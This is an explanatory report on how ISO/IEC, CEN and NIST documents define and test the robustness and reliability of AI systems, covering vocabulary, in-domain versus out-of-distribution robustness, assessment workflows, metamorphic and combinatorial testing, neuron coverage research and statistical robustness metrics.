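# Robustness and reliability of AI systems in technical standards and reports: definitions, testing methods and performance in use

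## What do standards mean by a robust and reliable AI system?

Engineers judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system will keep working outside the laboratory partly by its robustness and reliability. Robustness is the system's ability to maintain its level of performance when circumstances change. A speech recogniser is robust to background noise, for instance, if it still gets the words right in a café. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, repeatedly, over a stated period and under stated conditions. Both ideas are older than AI, but machine learning has made them harder to define precisely, because nobody writes the rules that turn an input into an output. Instead, training adjusts the weights on the links between a neural network's many simple processing elements until its outputs fit a set of examples. The network can behave in ways its developers did not expect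 when it receives an input unlike those examples.

### Who writes the documents, and what force they have

Most of the international texts come from SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1. JTC 1 is the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, BIS in India and ELOT in Greece, take part in the work, comment on drafts and vote. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have their own joint AI committee, JTC 21, which adopts international texts and drafts new ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes its own guidance free of charge, including *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. ISO and IEC sell most of their documents,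 though public previews usually include the definitions.

ISO sorts its publications by purpose. An International Standard gives agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics, and may set out test methods. Three of them matter here. ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), defines terminology. ISO/IEC 25059, *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2023), sets out a quality model for AI systems. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers proofs about neural networks.

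ISO publishes a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing or its members cannot yet agree. The document is meant for immediate use, with the idea of turning it into a full standard later. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), numbered TS 5723, is a Technical Specification. A Technical Report may contain survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art, but it sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot meaningfully claim to conform to one. Later standards keep referring to two Technical Reports, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), numbered TR 24028, and its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), numbered TR 24029-1.

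In December 2025, SC 42 circulated ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of 24029-3, on statistical methods. The 2021 report is descriptive, but this draft repeatedly uses "shall", which ISO uses to mark a requirement. At the Draft International Standard (DIS) stage, national bodies comment and vote, and the committee can still change anything. Nobody may refer to the draft as an International Standard until ISO publishes it.

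None of these documents binds a company by itself. CEN approved 25059 as a European Standard on 1 August 2024 without changing the text. Under the foreword to that edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2024), the national standards bodies of 34 countries had until February 2025 to make it a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. To have legal effect in the EU, a European standard must also be harmonised, meaning that a European standards body adopted it at the request of the European Commission, and the Commission must cite it in the Official Journal. A company that complies with it is then legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of a law such as the EU AI Act. Even a specialist paper, *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), mislabels TR 24029-1 as an "existing harmonised standard". CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a technical report,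 which contains no requirements for a company to comply with.

| Document | Subject | Type | Date and status | Open to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Trustworthiness in AI | Technical Report | May 2020 | Preview |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks, overview | Technical Report | March 2021 | Preview |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI terminology | International Standard | July 2022 | Preview |
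| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Vocabulary of trustworthiness | Technical Specification | July 2022 | Preview |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Managing AI risk | Voluntary guidance | 2023, under revision | Full text |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | International Standard | June 2023; vote on draft second edition closed March 2026 | Previews of both |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for neural networks | International Standard | 2023 | Preview |
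| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Statistical methods for neural networks | Draft | Draft of 8 December 2025 | Draft text |

### The vocabulary

Trustworthiness is the broadest term. ISO/IEC TR 24028 defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and lists characteristics that include reliability, availability, security, safety and usability, but not robustness or accuracy. Two years later, ISO/IEC TS 5723 kept the definition and added both to the list. Since the lists only give examples, the omission may mean little. The most important word in the definition is "verifiable", which TS 5723 explains as covering measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. Trust, by contrast, is a user's confidence that a system will behave as intended, and users can place great trust in a system that is not trustworthy. TR 24028 does not specify how trustworthy a system must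 be, because levels of trustworthiness are outside its scope.

There are now so many definitions that members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 built a working page, *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, to compare them. For example, TR 24028 and 22989 both define reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", a phrase borrowed from the information-security vocabulary. TS 5723, as NIST quotes it, uses the older engineering sense of performing as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The engineering sense is much more useful for testing because it specifies a time period. A draft by BIS, the Indian standards body, also uses time to distinguish reliability from testing. It describes testing as determining whether an output matches the expected output, and reliability as a prediction that a system will work without failure in real conditions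 over a specified time.

A camera that looks for pedestrians illustrates the difference. Suppose it misreads one frame in 10,000. At 30 frames a second, that is an error about every five and a half minutes. Whether the camera is reliable depends on whether the requirement counts a single bad frame as a failure, or only, say, ten in a row.

TS 5723 defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true or accepted values. NIST adds that anyone who reports accuracy should pair the figure with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use, and warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. ISO/IEC prefers the term "functional correctness" in 25059, meaning the degree to which a system provides correct results with the needed precision. Software engineers already use "performance efficiency" for speed and resource use, so "performance" alone can be confusing. Resilience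 is the ability to recover quickly after an incident, so a resilient system, unlike a robust one, may temporarily fall below its usual level of functioning.

The two kinds of evidence are verification, which confirms that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and validation, which confirms that it fulfils the requirements of a particular intended use. TR 24028 describes them as building the system right and building the right system. A speech recogniser that meets its specification on clean studio recordings passes verification, but it may fail validation for an emergency call centre because the specification was wrong for that use. In machine learning, "validation data" means data for comparing candidate models during development, so a good score on it is not validation in the standards' sense.

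### Where robustness sits in the quality model

ISO/IEC 25059 extends ISO/IEC 25010, an older quality model for ordinary software that divides product quality into characteristics such as security, maintainability and reliability, and divides each of these into sub-characteristics. For AI systems, the committee added robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability. The draft second edition, whose European version is CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), lists robustness alongside faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. The evaluation guidance TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) still uses "maturity" in place of faultlessness. CEN's catalogue lists the new edition for publication in July 2027.

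This placement sensibly implies that robustness alone doesn't make a system reliable. A recogniser that handles noise well but whose server is down for an hour a day is robust but unreliable. The reverse case fits the tree less well. A sorting camera in a sealed cabinet with fixed lighting may run for years without failure, then fail the first time somebody changes the lamp. It is reliable under its given conditions but not robust. Robustness is therefore better understood as contributing to reliability than as a requirement for it, and how much it contributes depends on how much the conditions will change.

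ISO/IEC also lists the circumstances under which functional correctness should hold. They include unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs, external interference, and "environmental conditions encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability". The last item makes reliability one of the circumstances of its own sub-characteristic, which is hard to read as anything but a drafting error. The list of bad inputs is the useful part because it gives testers a starting point.

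### "Under any circumstances"

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". A note shows that the committee intended this breadth and did not want to exclude even hardware failure. The same words appear in ISO/IEC 22989, 25059 and the draft of 24029-3.

Taken literally, the definition excludes every useful system, because some perturbations make inputs with different correct answers identical. A perturbation is an accidental or deliberate change to the input or the conditions. For example, a passing lorry may drown out both a caller who says "ja" and a caller who says "nein", so that a speech recogniser receives the same noise from each. It cannot dependably be right about both, and further training cannot recover the lost information. The systems that come nearest to complete stability are useless. A spam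 filter that lets every message through, for instance, gives the same output however the text is changed. ISO/IEC in effect accepts this limit in a note in 25059, which states that machine-learning systems do not usually provide functional correctness in all *observed* circumstances, let alone all possible ones.

The definition can be read more charitably as naming a scale, with "any circumstances" as its unreachable end. In 25059 robustness is a "degree", and the opening question in TR 24029-1 is to what degree a system has to be robust. That's a fair use of a definition, but "our system is robust" then has no definite meaning until somebody says how robust it is and against what. NIST takes softer wording from TS 5723, "under a variety of circumstances", which a real system can satisfy but which is no more specific. Unlike the ISO/IEC wording, NIST's also expects a robust system to perform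 in ways that minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. A system may therefore earn some credit for how it behaves once it can no longer maintain its level of performance.

Tamponi and colleagues show that the general idea of robustness leaves important details unspecified. Defining a robust model as one in which small changes in input cause small changes in output leaves open what counts as a small change and which output is meant. Requiring performance to stay similar under some perturbation leaves open which perturbation, which performance and how similar. They sort the missing details under two headings, robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*.

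"Of what" is the performance that has to hold, and the right measure depends on which errors do harm. For a filter that selects videos for children, precision matters most, meaning the share of selected videos that are harmless, because wrongly excluding a few good ones does little harm. A shop that uses a system to spot shoplifters may prefer recall, the share of actual shoplifters the system catches, and accept false alarms. A perturbation can sharply lower one of these measures without changing the other. "To what" is the set of changes under which performance has to hold. Deliberate attacks matter a great deal for a self-driving car but perhaps not at all for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, which seems right, because the same network can be robust in one hospital and fragile in another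 that has a different scanner.

TR 24029-1 gives an example of a bad robustness goal, which is that a trained network be "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained". ISO/IEC points out that a network may meet this goal fully or not at all, depending on the input chosen. A usable goal, with invented numbers, would be that for adult speakers of German as spoken in Germany, on telephone recordings, the share of wrongly recognised words rises by no more than two percentage points when background speech is present at up to a quarter of the speaker's loudness. This goal specifies a performance measure, a tolerance, a perturbation with a limit on its size, and a domain of use, which is the inputs and conditions for which the system is designed. If any of these were missing, two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts.

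### Inside and outside the domain

The example of the German speech recogniser comes from the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which uses it to distinguish two kinds of robustness. The intended domain is German as spoken in Germany. *In-domain* robustness concerns unusual conditions within that domain, such as distant voices in the background, a cheap microphone or a corrupted audio file. It also covers rare words and English technical terms that have become part of German. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) robustness concerns inputs from outside the domain, such as speech from a speaker of Austrian German, whose vocabulary and pronunciation differ. A tester can use Austrian German alone, add Swiss German, or include every variety, even those of Belgium and Liechtenstein. Testing on Austrian German does not imply that the system is designed for Austrians, but a buyer in Vienna can use the results to judge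 how it would perform there.

The draft also counts a change in the mix of inputs as an OOD matter, even when no single input is new. Its example is a system whose domain contains equal numbers of men and women but which is then used on a population that is 80% men. To illustrate with invented figures, a speech recogniser that gets 95% of words right for women and 85% for men would score 90% overall on the balanced population and 87% on the new one, even though the model and the kinds of recording are the same.

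Whoever defines the domain largely determines whether a test result is labelled in-domain or OOD, so the description of the domain is more informative than the label. If the developer had written only "German", Austrian speech would be in the domain, and the same errors would count as a product defect rather than a reason to caution users. The draft is slightly inconsistent about the boundary. It places differently distributed data under OOD robustness, but describes robustness to distribution shift (a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use) under in-domain assessment.

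For this reason, the draft's documentation requirement may matter more than its definitions. An organisation that runs a statistical assessment "shall define and document" the intended domain with its relevant attributes. It must state whether it is assessing in-domain or OOD robustness, and give the alternate domains or the criteria for what counts as atypical. If the chosen method requires it, the organisation must also specify how the system should respond to a perturbation, for example by keeping its output unchanged or changing it only within a limit. The draft also allows for a system that is robust by organisational means. Such a system detects strange inputs and hands over to a human operator, and the tester measures how well it detects them. These requirements partly answer the complaint of Tamponi and colleagues that general standards leave too much to interpretation, because the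 organisation must now put its interpretation in writing. The organisation still chooses what to write, including the threshold for passing, and need only justify its choices.

### The workflow

TR 24029-1 sets out six steps for an assessment.

1. *State the robustness goals.* The team identifies what it will test and the metrics that would show success. Together these form the decision criteria, which stakeholders may have to approve.
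2. *Plan the tests.* The team picks its methods, sets up the environment, and defines the data, including ranges, types and edge cases. The product is a testing protocol, a document with the rationale, design, analysis and record-keeping of the tests. For its contents ISO/IEC points to the investigation plan of a clinical trial.
3. *Conduct the tests* according to the protocol, in the real world, in simulation or in both.
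4. *Analyse the outcome* with the metrics from step 1.
5. *Interpret the results*, so that they can inform a decision.
6. *Decide* whether the system has met the objectives. If it hasn't, the team works out why and returns to whichever earlier step needs repair.

It is useful to separate analysis from interpretation, even though they look like a single step. For the German recogniser, analysis might show that background speech raises the share of wrongly recognised words by 1.6 percentage points, which is within the limit of two. When interpreting this result, the team might notice that nearly all of the rise comes from older speakers, or that the background voices in the test set were all reading the news. The result would still be within the limit, but it would be less obvious what the team should decide.

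After a failure, ISO/IEC allows the team to add goals, change or add metrics, and plan the tests again. This is sometimes appropriate, since the first metric may have measured the wrong thing, but it can also make the assessment less rigorous by letting the team keep adjusting until something passes. Clinical trials suggest a remedy, which is to write the protocol before seeing results and keep every version, including the failures. A reader of a test report should ask how many times the team revised its plan and tested again.

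Data also need scrutiny. The report mostly leaves aside how data are sourced, but it lists what can affect the result: scale, diversity, the range of outliers, whether the data are real or synthetic, and how the developer split them between training and testing. It also notes that there is no general method for judging whether a dataset is relevant, and that people often rely on their own judgement.

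### Three families of methods

For step 2, TR 24029-1 offers statistical, formal and empirical methods, and ISO/IEC attaches a question to each.

Statistical methods, the most common kind, run the system on specified datasets and compute metrics to check whether a property reaches a target threshold, much as a factory might measure how many defective units it produces. To assess robustness, testers measure how these metrics change when conditions change. For the recogniser, this means scoring the same recordings with and without the background voices, then applying a statistical test to decide whether the model is robust enough for the goal.

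Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a property holds over a whole set of inputs, for example that the system *always* operates within its specified safety bounds. After a change, the proof still applies only if the new conditions lie inside the region it covers. ISO/IEC 24029-2 distinguishes demonstrating from proving: statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but it is not enough to prove it. A formal method may also find a counterexample or reach no verdict.

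Empirical methods use experiment, observation and expert judgement to assess whether a system behaves satisfactorily in a given scenario and continues to do so in others. One example is a field trial, in which a restricted group of users may try the system in the situations it is meant for. Statistical testing is also empirical in the ordinary sense, but ISO/IEC distinguishes the two by reproducibility. Two laboratories with the same dataset and metric should get the same statistical result, whereas two experts watching the same trial may disagree. An assessment therefore usually needs both kinds of method. For example, a speech recogniser may get 99 words in 100 right on a recording but miss the word "nicht" (not), which a listener will notice at once.

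According to TR 24029-1, each method targets only part of robustness. The assessor combines several partial indicators, but together they do not measure robustness as a whole. The report also describes limits to the methods. Adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to make the system fail) expose "built-in malfunctions" in deep neural networks, and the known countermeasures are only partly effective. In testing generally, the variation of inputs is "unlikely to be large enough to provide any guarantees on system performance".

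There are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. A billion test images would cover almost none of them. Most of these possible images are meaningless noise that no camera will produce, so the set that matters is far smaller. But nobody can list that set, and a tester who samples from it relies on the sample resembling what the system will later meet. The report also describes a limit on what it calls validation approaches, which here seems to mean formal methods. A network has so many inputs and parameters that the mathematics usually has to use approximations.

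## How does testing a learned system differ from testing ordinary software?

Ordinary software testing starts from a specification. For example, a payroll program might be required to deduct 20% tax from monthly pay above €1,000. A tester can work out by hand that someone who earns €3,000 a month owes €400, then check that the program gives the same figure. If it doesn't, the program has a defect, and a programmer can find and correct the lines that cause it.

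Almost every step of testing is harder for a learned system than for ordinary software. No developer can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so training examples take the place of the specification. A mistake in the examples can become a mistake in the system even if all the code is correct. If the people who labelled the photographs skipped pedestrians in wheelchairs, the network will probably miss them too. To fix this, the team adds examples and retrains the network. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so the team also has to rerun the tests that the old version passed.

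Some systems, including many language models that choose each word partly at random, give different outputs for the same input. A system that fails one time in five will pass a single run 80% of the time, so people who test agents (AI systems that carry out a task over several steps) repeat each task.

According to the ISO/IEC Technical Report *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (TR 29119-11, 2020), the main challenge in testing a learned system is that testers often don't know the right answer. The difficulty of deciding whether a test has passed is called the *test oracle problem*. A *test oracle* is any source of information used to decide this, such as a specification, a similar program or a human expert. Finding the right answer for a shadow on a lung scan may require a biopsy, and a forecast of next year's electricity demand can't be checked until the year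 is over.

Even a labelled test set is an imperfect oracle. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2, 2025) calls an item's labelled value its "ground truth" and cautions in a note that this value may not match the real world. If 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a system that is always right scores 97%, and a system that scores 99% must have reproduced at least two-thirds of the labellers' mistakes.

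### What ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 adds

ISO, IEC and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publish the 29119 series of standards for testing any kind of software. Part 1 introduces the concepts, Part 2 describes test processes, Part 3 covers documentation and Part 4 collects techniques for designing tests. TS 42119-2, a Technical Specification published in November 2025, explains how to apply the series to AI.

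The free preview of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which runs as far as the common test types, uses "shall" for three requirements. Organisations must test AI systems in accordance with Part 2 of the older series, document the tests in accordance with Part 3, and determine suitable treatments for the risks that testing can address. TS 42119-2 does not make Part 4, which covers test techniques, binding. The three requirements should produce an orderly, well-documented process, but they leave the choice of tests to the organisation.

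That choice depends on risk. The team first lists what could go wrong. It can do this by going through the development process and the system's functions, model, data, inputs and outputs, or by using the characteristics in quality models such as ISO/IEC 25059 as a checklist. It then estimates how severe and how likely each problem is, combines the two into a level of exposure, ranks the results, and picks a treatment for each risk. ISO/IEC warns that treating one risk can create or worsen another, and that the best treatment is sometimes a contingency plan rather than a test.

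TS 42119-2 lists four common test levels, which run from single units of code to acceptance by the user. It adds two more for AI, data quality testing and model testing, which typically come between unit and integration testing. The table applies all six levels to an invented speech recogniser for an emergency call centre.

| Level | What the team tests | A risk it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Unit testing | Code beneath the level of the model | A function cuts off the last second of each recording |
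| Data quality testing | The data behind the model | The recordings include almost no callers over 70 |
| Model testing | The trained model | The model mishears street names |
| Integration testing | The connections between components | The dispatch software drops accented letters |
| System testing | The complete system | Transcripts arrive too late when many people call at once |
| Acceptance testing | The system in its users' hands | Dispatchers cannot correct a wrong address quickly |

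This division is useful because a good result at one level implies little about the next. The model might transcribe every street name correctly while the dispatcher still sees the wrong one. The division also helps a team find the cause of a failure. If the recogniser does badly on older callers, the data tests show whether the training set contained enough of them. If a system has several models, ISO/IEC expects the team to test the data and the model separately for each. It also calls for repeating the model tests periodically once the system is in use.

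ISO/IEC lists familiar techniques for designing individual tests, including equivalence partitioning, boundary value analysis, decision tables and branch testing. *Equivalence partitioning* divides the inputs into groups that the system should treat alike and tests a few members of each. In the payroll program, every salary above the threshold goes through the same formula, so testing one or two is enough. The assumption that a group's members will be treated alike is much weaker for a network, which may recognise one pedestrian in a red coat and miss the next. The groups are still a good way to check that a test set leaves nothing out, but each group needs many examples.

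TS 42119-2 seems to have begun as a replacement for TR 29119-11. In *AI and Quality* (June 2023), Smith, who convened the joint working group on AI testing, still called the coming specification TS 29119-11. The scope then changed. The committee draft of December 2024 was meant to describe testing techniques and how to use AI metrics with them, according to ISO/IEC, whereas the published text starts from risks and works towards techniques.

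Like the older report, the new document covers test levels across the life cycle and special coverage measures for AI, but it is a specification with requirements rather than a set of guidelines. It also devotes much more space to data. Its 46 defined terms do not include "test oracle", "metamorphic testing" or "neuron coverage", all of which TR 29119-11 defines, so the 2020 report remains useful for its vocabulary. ISO/IEC had completed a review of the 2020 report by June 2026 and still listed it as published.

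Three companion parts were still unpublished in the summer of 2026. The furthest along is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, which covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. ISO/IEC sent the first final draft back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). A second draft reached the approval stage in February 2026 and was still the latest version on sale in August (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

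Work on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which covers red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), began in April 2025. Singapore proposed Part 8, which covers systems that generate text from prompts. SC 42 considered it at a meeting in Singapore in April 2026, as IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported, and by June a working group had drafted ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*. Teams that test chatbots can use a published specification for testing AI in general, but the one meant for systems like theirs has not yet been published.

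### Testing without the right answer

One way around the oracle problem is *back-to-back testing*, which uses a second system in place of the oracle. The tester gives both systems the same inputs and examines the cases where they disagree. This works best if the systems are independent. Two networks trained on the same photographs may miss the same pedestrians, in which case the comparison will not reveal the error.

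*Metamorphic testing* needs only one system. The tester runs the system on an input, changes the input in a known way, runs the system again and checks whether the output changed as it should. ISO/IEC calls the first input the source test case and the second the follow-up test case. The *metamorphic relation* is the rule for how their outputs should relate.

Take an invented network that estimates the sale price of flats:

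1. The tester enters a flat of 70 square metres. The network estimates £210,000. Nobody knows what the flat would really fetch.
2. The tester changes the floor area to 80 square metres and leaves everything else as it was.
3. The relation is that a larger flat, otherwise identical, should not be worth less.
4. The network estimates £204,000 for the larger flat, which breaks the relation.

At least one of the two estimates must be wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the price of either flat. A computer can repeat the procedure on thousands of flats that have never been sold.

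The method checks whether the outputs are consistent, not whether they are correct. A network that doubles every price would pass this test, and so would one that answers £200,000 for every flat. A second relation, that the larger flat should be worth strictly more, would catch the constant answer but not the doubling. The relation itself also needs checking, because it is a claim about the world and may have exceptions. One broken relation in a payroll program means a bug, but a learned system is likely to fail a few tests in thousands, so the team has to decide beforehand what share of failures it will accept.

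Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied similar ideas to language in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a method called CheckList. A tester draws up a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and the columns are three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* uses short, simple sentences with known answers, much like a unit test.
- An *invariance test* changes something that should not matter and expects the same output.
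- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should push the output one way, or at least not the other.

The last two are metamorphic tests. Templates with gaps for nouns, verbs and adjectives let the tester produce hundreds of sentences from one idea.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Google's service at the time failed 76.4% of a set of simple negation tests, with sentences such as "I can't say I recommend the food". It failed 20.8% of invariance tests that swapped place names in tweets about airlines. It also failed 34.6% of directional tests, which added a plainly negative phrase, such as "You are lame", and counted a failure if the service then rated the text noticeably more positive.

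These numbers are out of date, because they describe services from 2020 that are far weaker than current language models. They also don't measure how often ordinary users would see an error, since the testers chose sentences to probe for weaknesses. The finding that a structured grid helps people find bugs has lasted better. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

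Invariance tests require judgement about which changes should leave the output the same. Replacing Chicago with Dallas should not alter a tweet's sentiment, but replacing it with Chernobyl might. Unlike a test of how far accuracy drops on altered data, an invariance test needs no labels, so a system can pass by giving the same wrong answer before and after the change.

### Choosing combinations of conditions

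Failures often come from combinations of conditions that are harmless alone, such as darkness and a dusty lens. *Combinatorial testing* chooses tests that cover specified combinations. The most popular form, according to ISO/IEC, is *pairwise testing*, in which every value of each condition appears in at least one test with every value of every other condition.

Consider a pedestrian detector and four conditions with three values each. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 full combinations, but these nine cover every pair:

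| Test | Light | Weather | Place | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | City | Clean |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Suburb | Wet |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Country | Dusty |
| 4 | Dusk | Dry | Suburb | Dusty |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Country | Clean |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | City | Wet |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Country | Wet |
| 8 | Night | Rain | City | Dusty |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Suburb | Clean |

Nine tests is also the minimum, because there are 54 combinations of values to cover and each test covers six. The 54 come from the six possible pairs of the four conditions, each of which has nine combinations of values.

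The nine tests include only a third of the possible combinations of three conditions, so they would miss a fault that appears only on foggy nights in the city. For a learned system, each row has to represent a batch of images instead of a single one. With 200 images per row, the team needs 1,800 images, compared with 16,200 for all 81 combinations. The method also depends on somebody thinking of the right conditions. If the detector fails on people with umbrellas and "umbrella" is not a column, no arrangement of the rows will reliably reveal the fault.

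### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Programmers also judge a set of tests by *code coverage*, the share of the program's code that the tests run, because tests cannot expose a bug in a line they never run. *Neuron coverage* applies the same idea to neural networks. ISO/IEC defines it as the share of a network's neurons (its simple processing elements) that a set of tests activates. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds zero. If 50 photographs together activate 820 of a network's 1,000 neurons, coverage is 82%.

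ISO/IEC's report lists stricter coverage measures. *Threshold coverage* counts only neurons whose value exceeds a chosen level between 0 and 1, and *sign change coverage* counts only neurons whose value is above zero in some tests and zero or below in others.

The analogy with code is weak, however. A line of code performs a specific function, whereas a network distributes most of its computation across many neurons, and the same neuron can be active for both correct and incorrect outputs.

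Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed the measure in *DeepXplore*. Their program altered inputs to make several networks for the same task disagree and to activate neurons that earlier tests had left inactive. It found thousands of errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that a search for disagreement would find errors anyway, so the result does not show that coverage helped. They found adversarial examples spread throughout the regions that such measures define, and concluded that the earlier successes probably came from the search for adversarial inputs.

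Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to existing attack algorithms to reward activating a wider variety of neurons, then compared the resulting sets of tests. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular output classes.

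Artificially altered images may be a poor guide to real faults. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) used natural inputs in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They grouped similar misclassified images, treated each group as one fault, and compared how well different measures identified the test sets that revealed the most faults. Coverage did poorly, while a measure of how varied the images themselves were did far better and was quicker to compute.

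The evidence against using neuron coverage as a target or as grounds for a pass is therefore fairly strong. Neuron coverage of 95% is a very poor guide to how many faults remain. Variety in the inputs is a better target.

### NIST's outline for a broader standard

NIST has proposed a general framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It is part of the "zero drafts" project, announced in March 2025, in which NIST writes a thorough proposal with public input and then gives it to a standards body, which can change it. NIST took comments on the framework's *Outline* (2025) until 12 September 2025, and the finished draft would go to the US committee that works with SC 42. NIST leaves out detailed instructions on methods because it thinks the field is moving too fast to standardise them.

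Much of the outline distinguishes between related terms. Evaluation is the broadest, and means determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one method among many. NIST reserves the word "testing" for measuring defined characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, so user interviews would count as evaluation but not testing. ISO/IEC uses the word much more loosely in TS 42119-2, for any activities that help people to discover or evaluate a system's properties. The same exercise could therefore be a test under one document but not the other, and SC 42 would have to settle this difference if it took up the draft.

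The outline also casts some doubt on testing in levels. Engineers usually manage complexity by checking the parts separately and then how they fit together. NIST argues that this is hard for many AI systems because models behave unpredictably, components influence one another in several directions, and people use the finished system in ways that change its behaviour. As a result, it concludes, evaluators often have to adapt unit and integration testing or find them difficult to apply. The levels in TS 42119-2 are still useful, since a bad dataset is worth finding early, but these difficulties are a good reason to give more weight to tests of the whole system.

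NIST also acknowledges trade-offs in measurement. A team can measure "user satisfaction" using numbers that a computer collects automatically, such as how often people repeat a question. The result is easier to reproduce but may no longer capture whether users are satisfied. A survey measures satisfaction more directly but less precisely. NIST wants reports to state what the evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and how long they are likely to remain valid.

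The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, welcomed the outline but asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It compared such systems with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Requirements for the classifier are fairly easy to write because its inputs, outputs and risks are narrow, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum wanted the guidance to draw on its own technical reports. Its members have an obvious interest in that, but the problem the Forum describes is real.

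Its other requests included:

- a clear distinction between a model and the system around it, because safeguards in the system change behaviour;
- a statement of whether the standard covers conformity assessment as well as tests during development;
- attention to *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do with other tools;
- the involvement of subject experts, such as virologists for biological risks.

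The request about models and systems is the easiest to meet, since TS 42119-2 already defines both terms.

As of 30 July 2026, NIST had still published only the outline of its document on testing. The project's other document, on how to describe models and datasets to the public, had reached a first public draft that month.

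## How is robustness measured on test data, and how many tests are enough?

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes five ways to measure a neural network's robustness by running it on real or simulated inputs. BSI, the British standards body, opened the draft to comment on 2 February 2026 (*BS ISO/IEC 24029-3*, 2026). Voting by national bodies closed on 28 April, according to ISO's project record, and in June ISO still listed the document as under development.

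### Five procedures

The most direct method is to score the system in both expected and unexpected conditions and calculate the difference. For example, if a network that classifies street photographs by whether they show a pedestrian gets 95% right in clear weather and 91% right in fog, its performance drop is four percentage points. ISO considers this method especially useful for out-of-distribution conditions.

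A tester who understands a perturbation well enough to model it can instead count how often it breaks a stated expectation, as CheckList's invariance tests do. For example, adding a random web address to the end of a tweet should not change whether a program rates the tweet as positive. The failure rate is the share of tweets whose rating changes.

The drop in accuracy and the failure rate can differ on the same data. Suppose a tester adds artificial fog to 2,000 clear photographs, and the network's answer changes from right to wrong on 90 of them and from wrong to right on 10. The network gets 80 fewer images right, so accuracy falls by four percentage points. But its answer changed on 100 images, which is a failure rate of 5%.

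*Separability metrics* estimate the smallest change to an input that can alter the network's decision. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" is 2 higher than the score for "no pedestrian", and changing the image by one unit can shift this difference by at most 10. Then no change smaller than 0.2 units can reverse the decision. The maximum rate of change, here 10, is called a Lipschitz constant. Testers usually can't calculate it exactly for a large network, so they sample rates of change near the image and estimate the maximum using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods.

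If the estimate is 8 instead of 10, the supposedly safe distance becomes 0.25 units, which is too large. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) notes that, in practice, a similar method by Weng and others often gave a "lower bound" larger than the smallest change already known to fool the network.

*Curvature analysis* assumes that real data occupy a small, smooth part of the space of possible inputs. Photographs of streets, for instance, form something like a thin sheet within that space, called a manifold. The network's outputs form another sheet. According to the draft, a flatter output sheet indicates a more robust network, because changes in the input affect it less. However, a network that gives the same answer to every photograph has the simplest output of all, so curvature means little without an accuracy figure.

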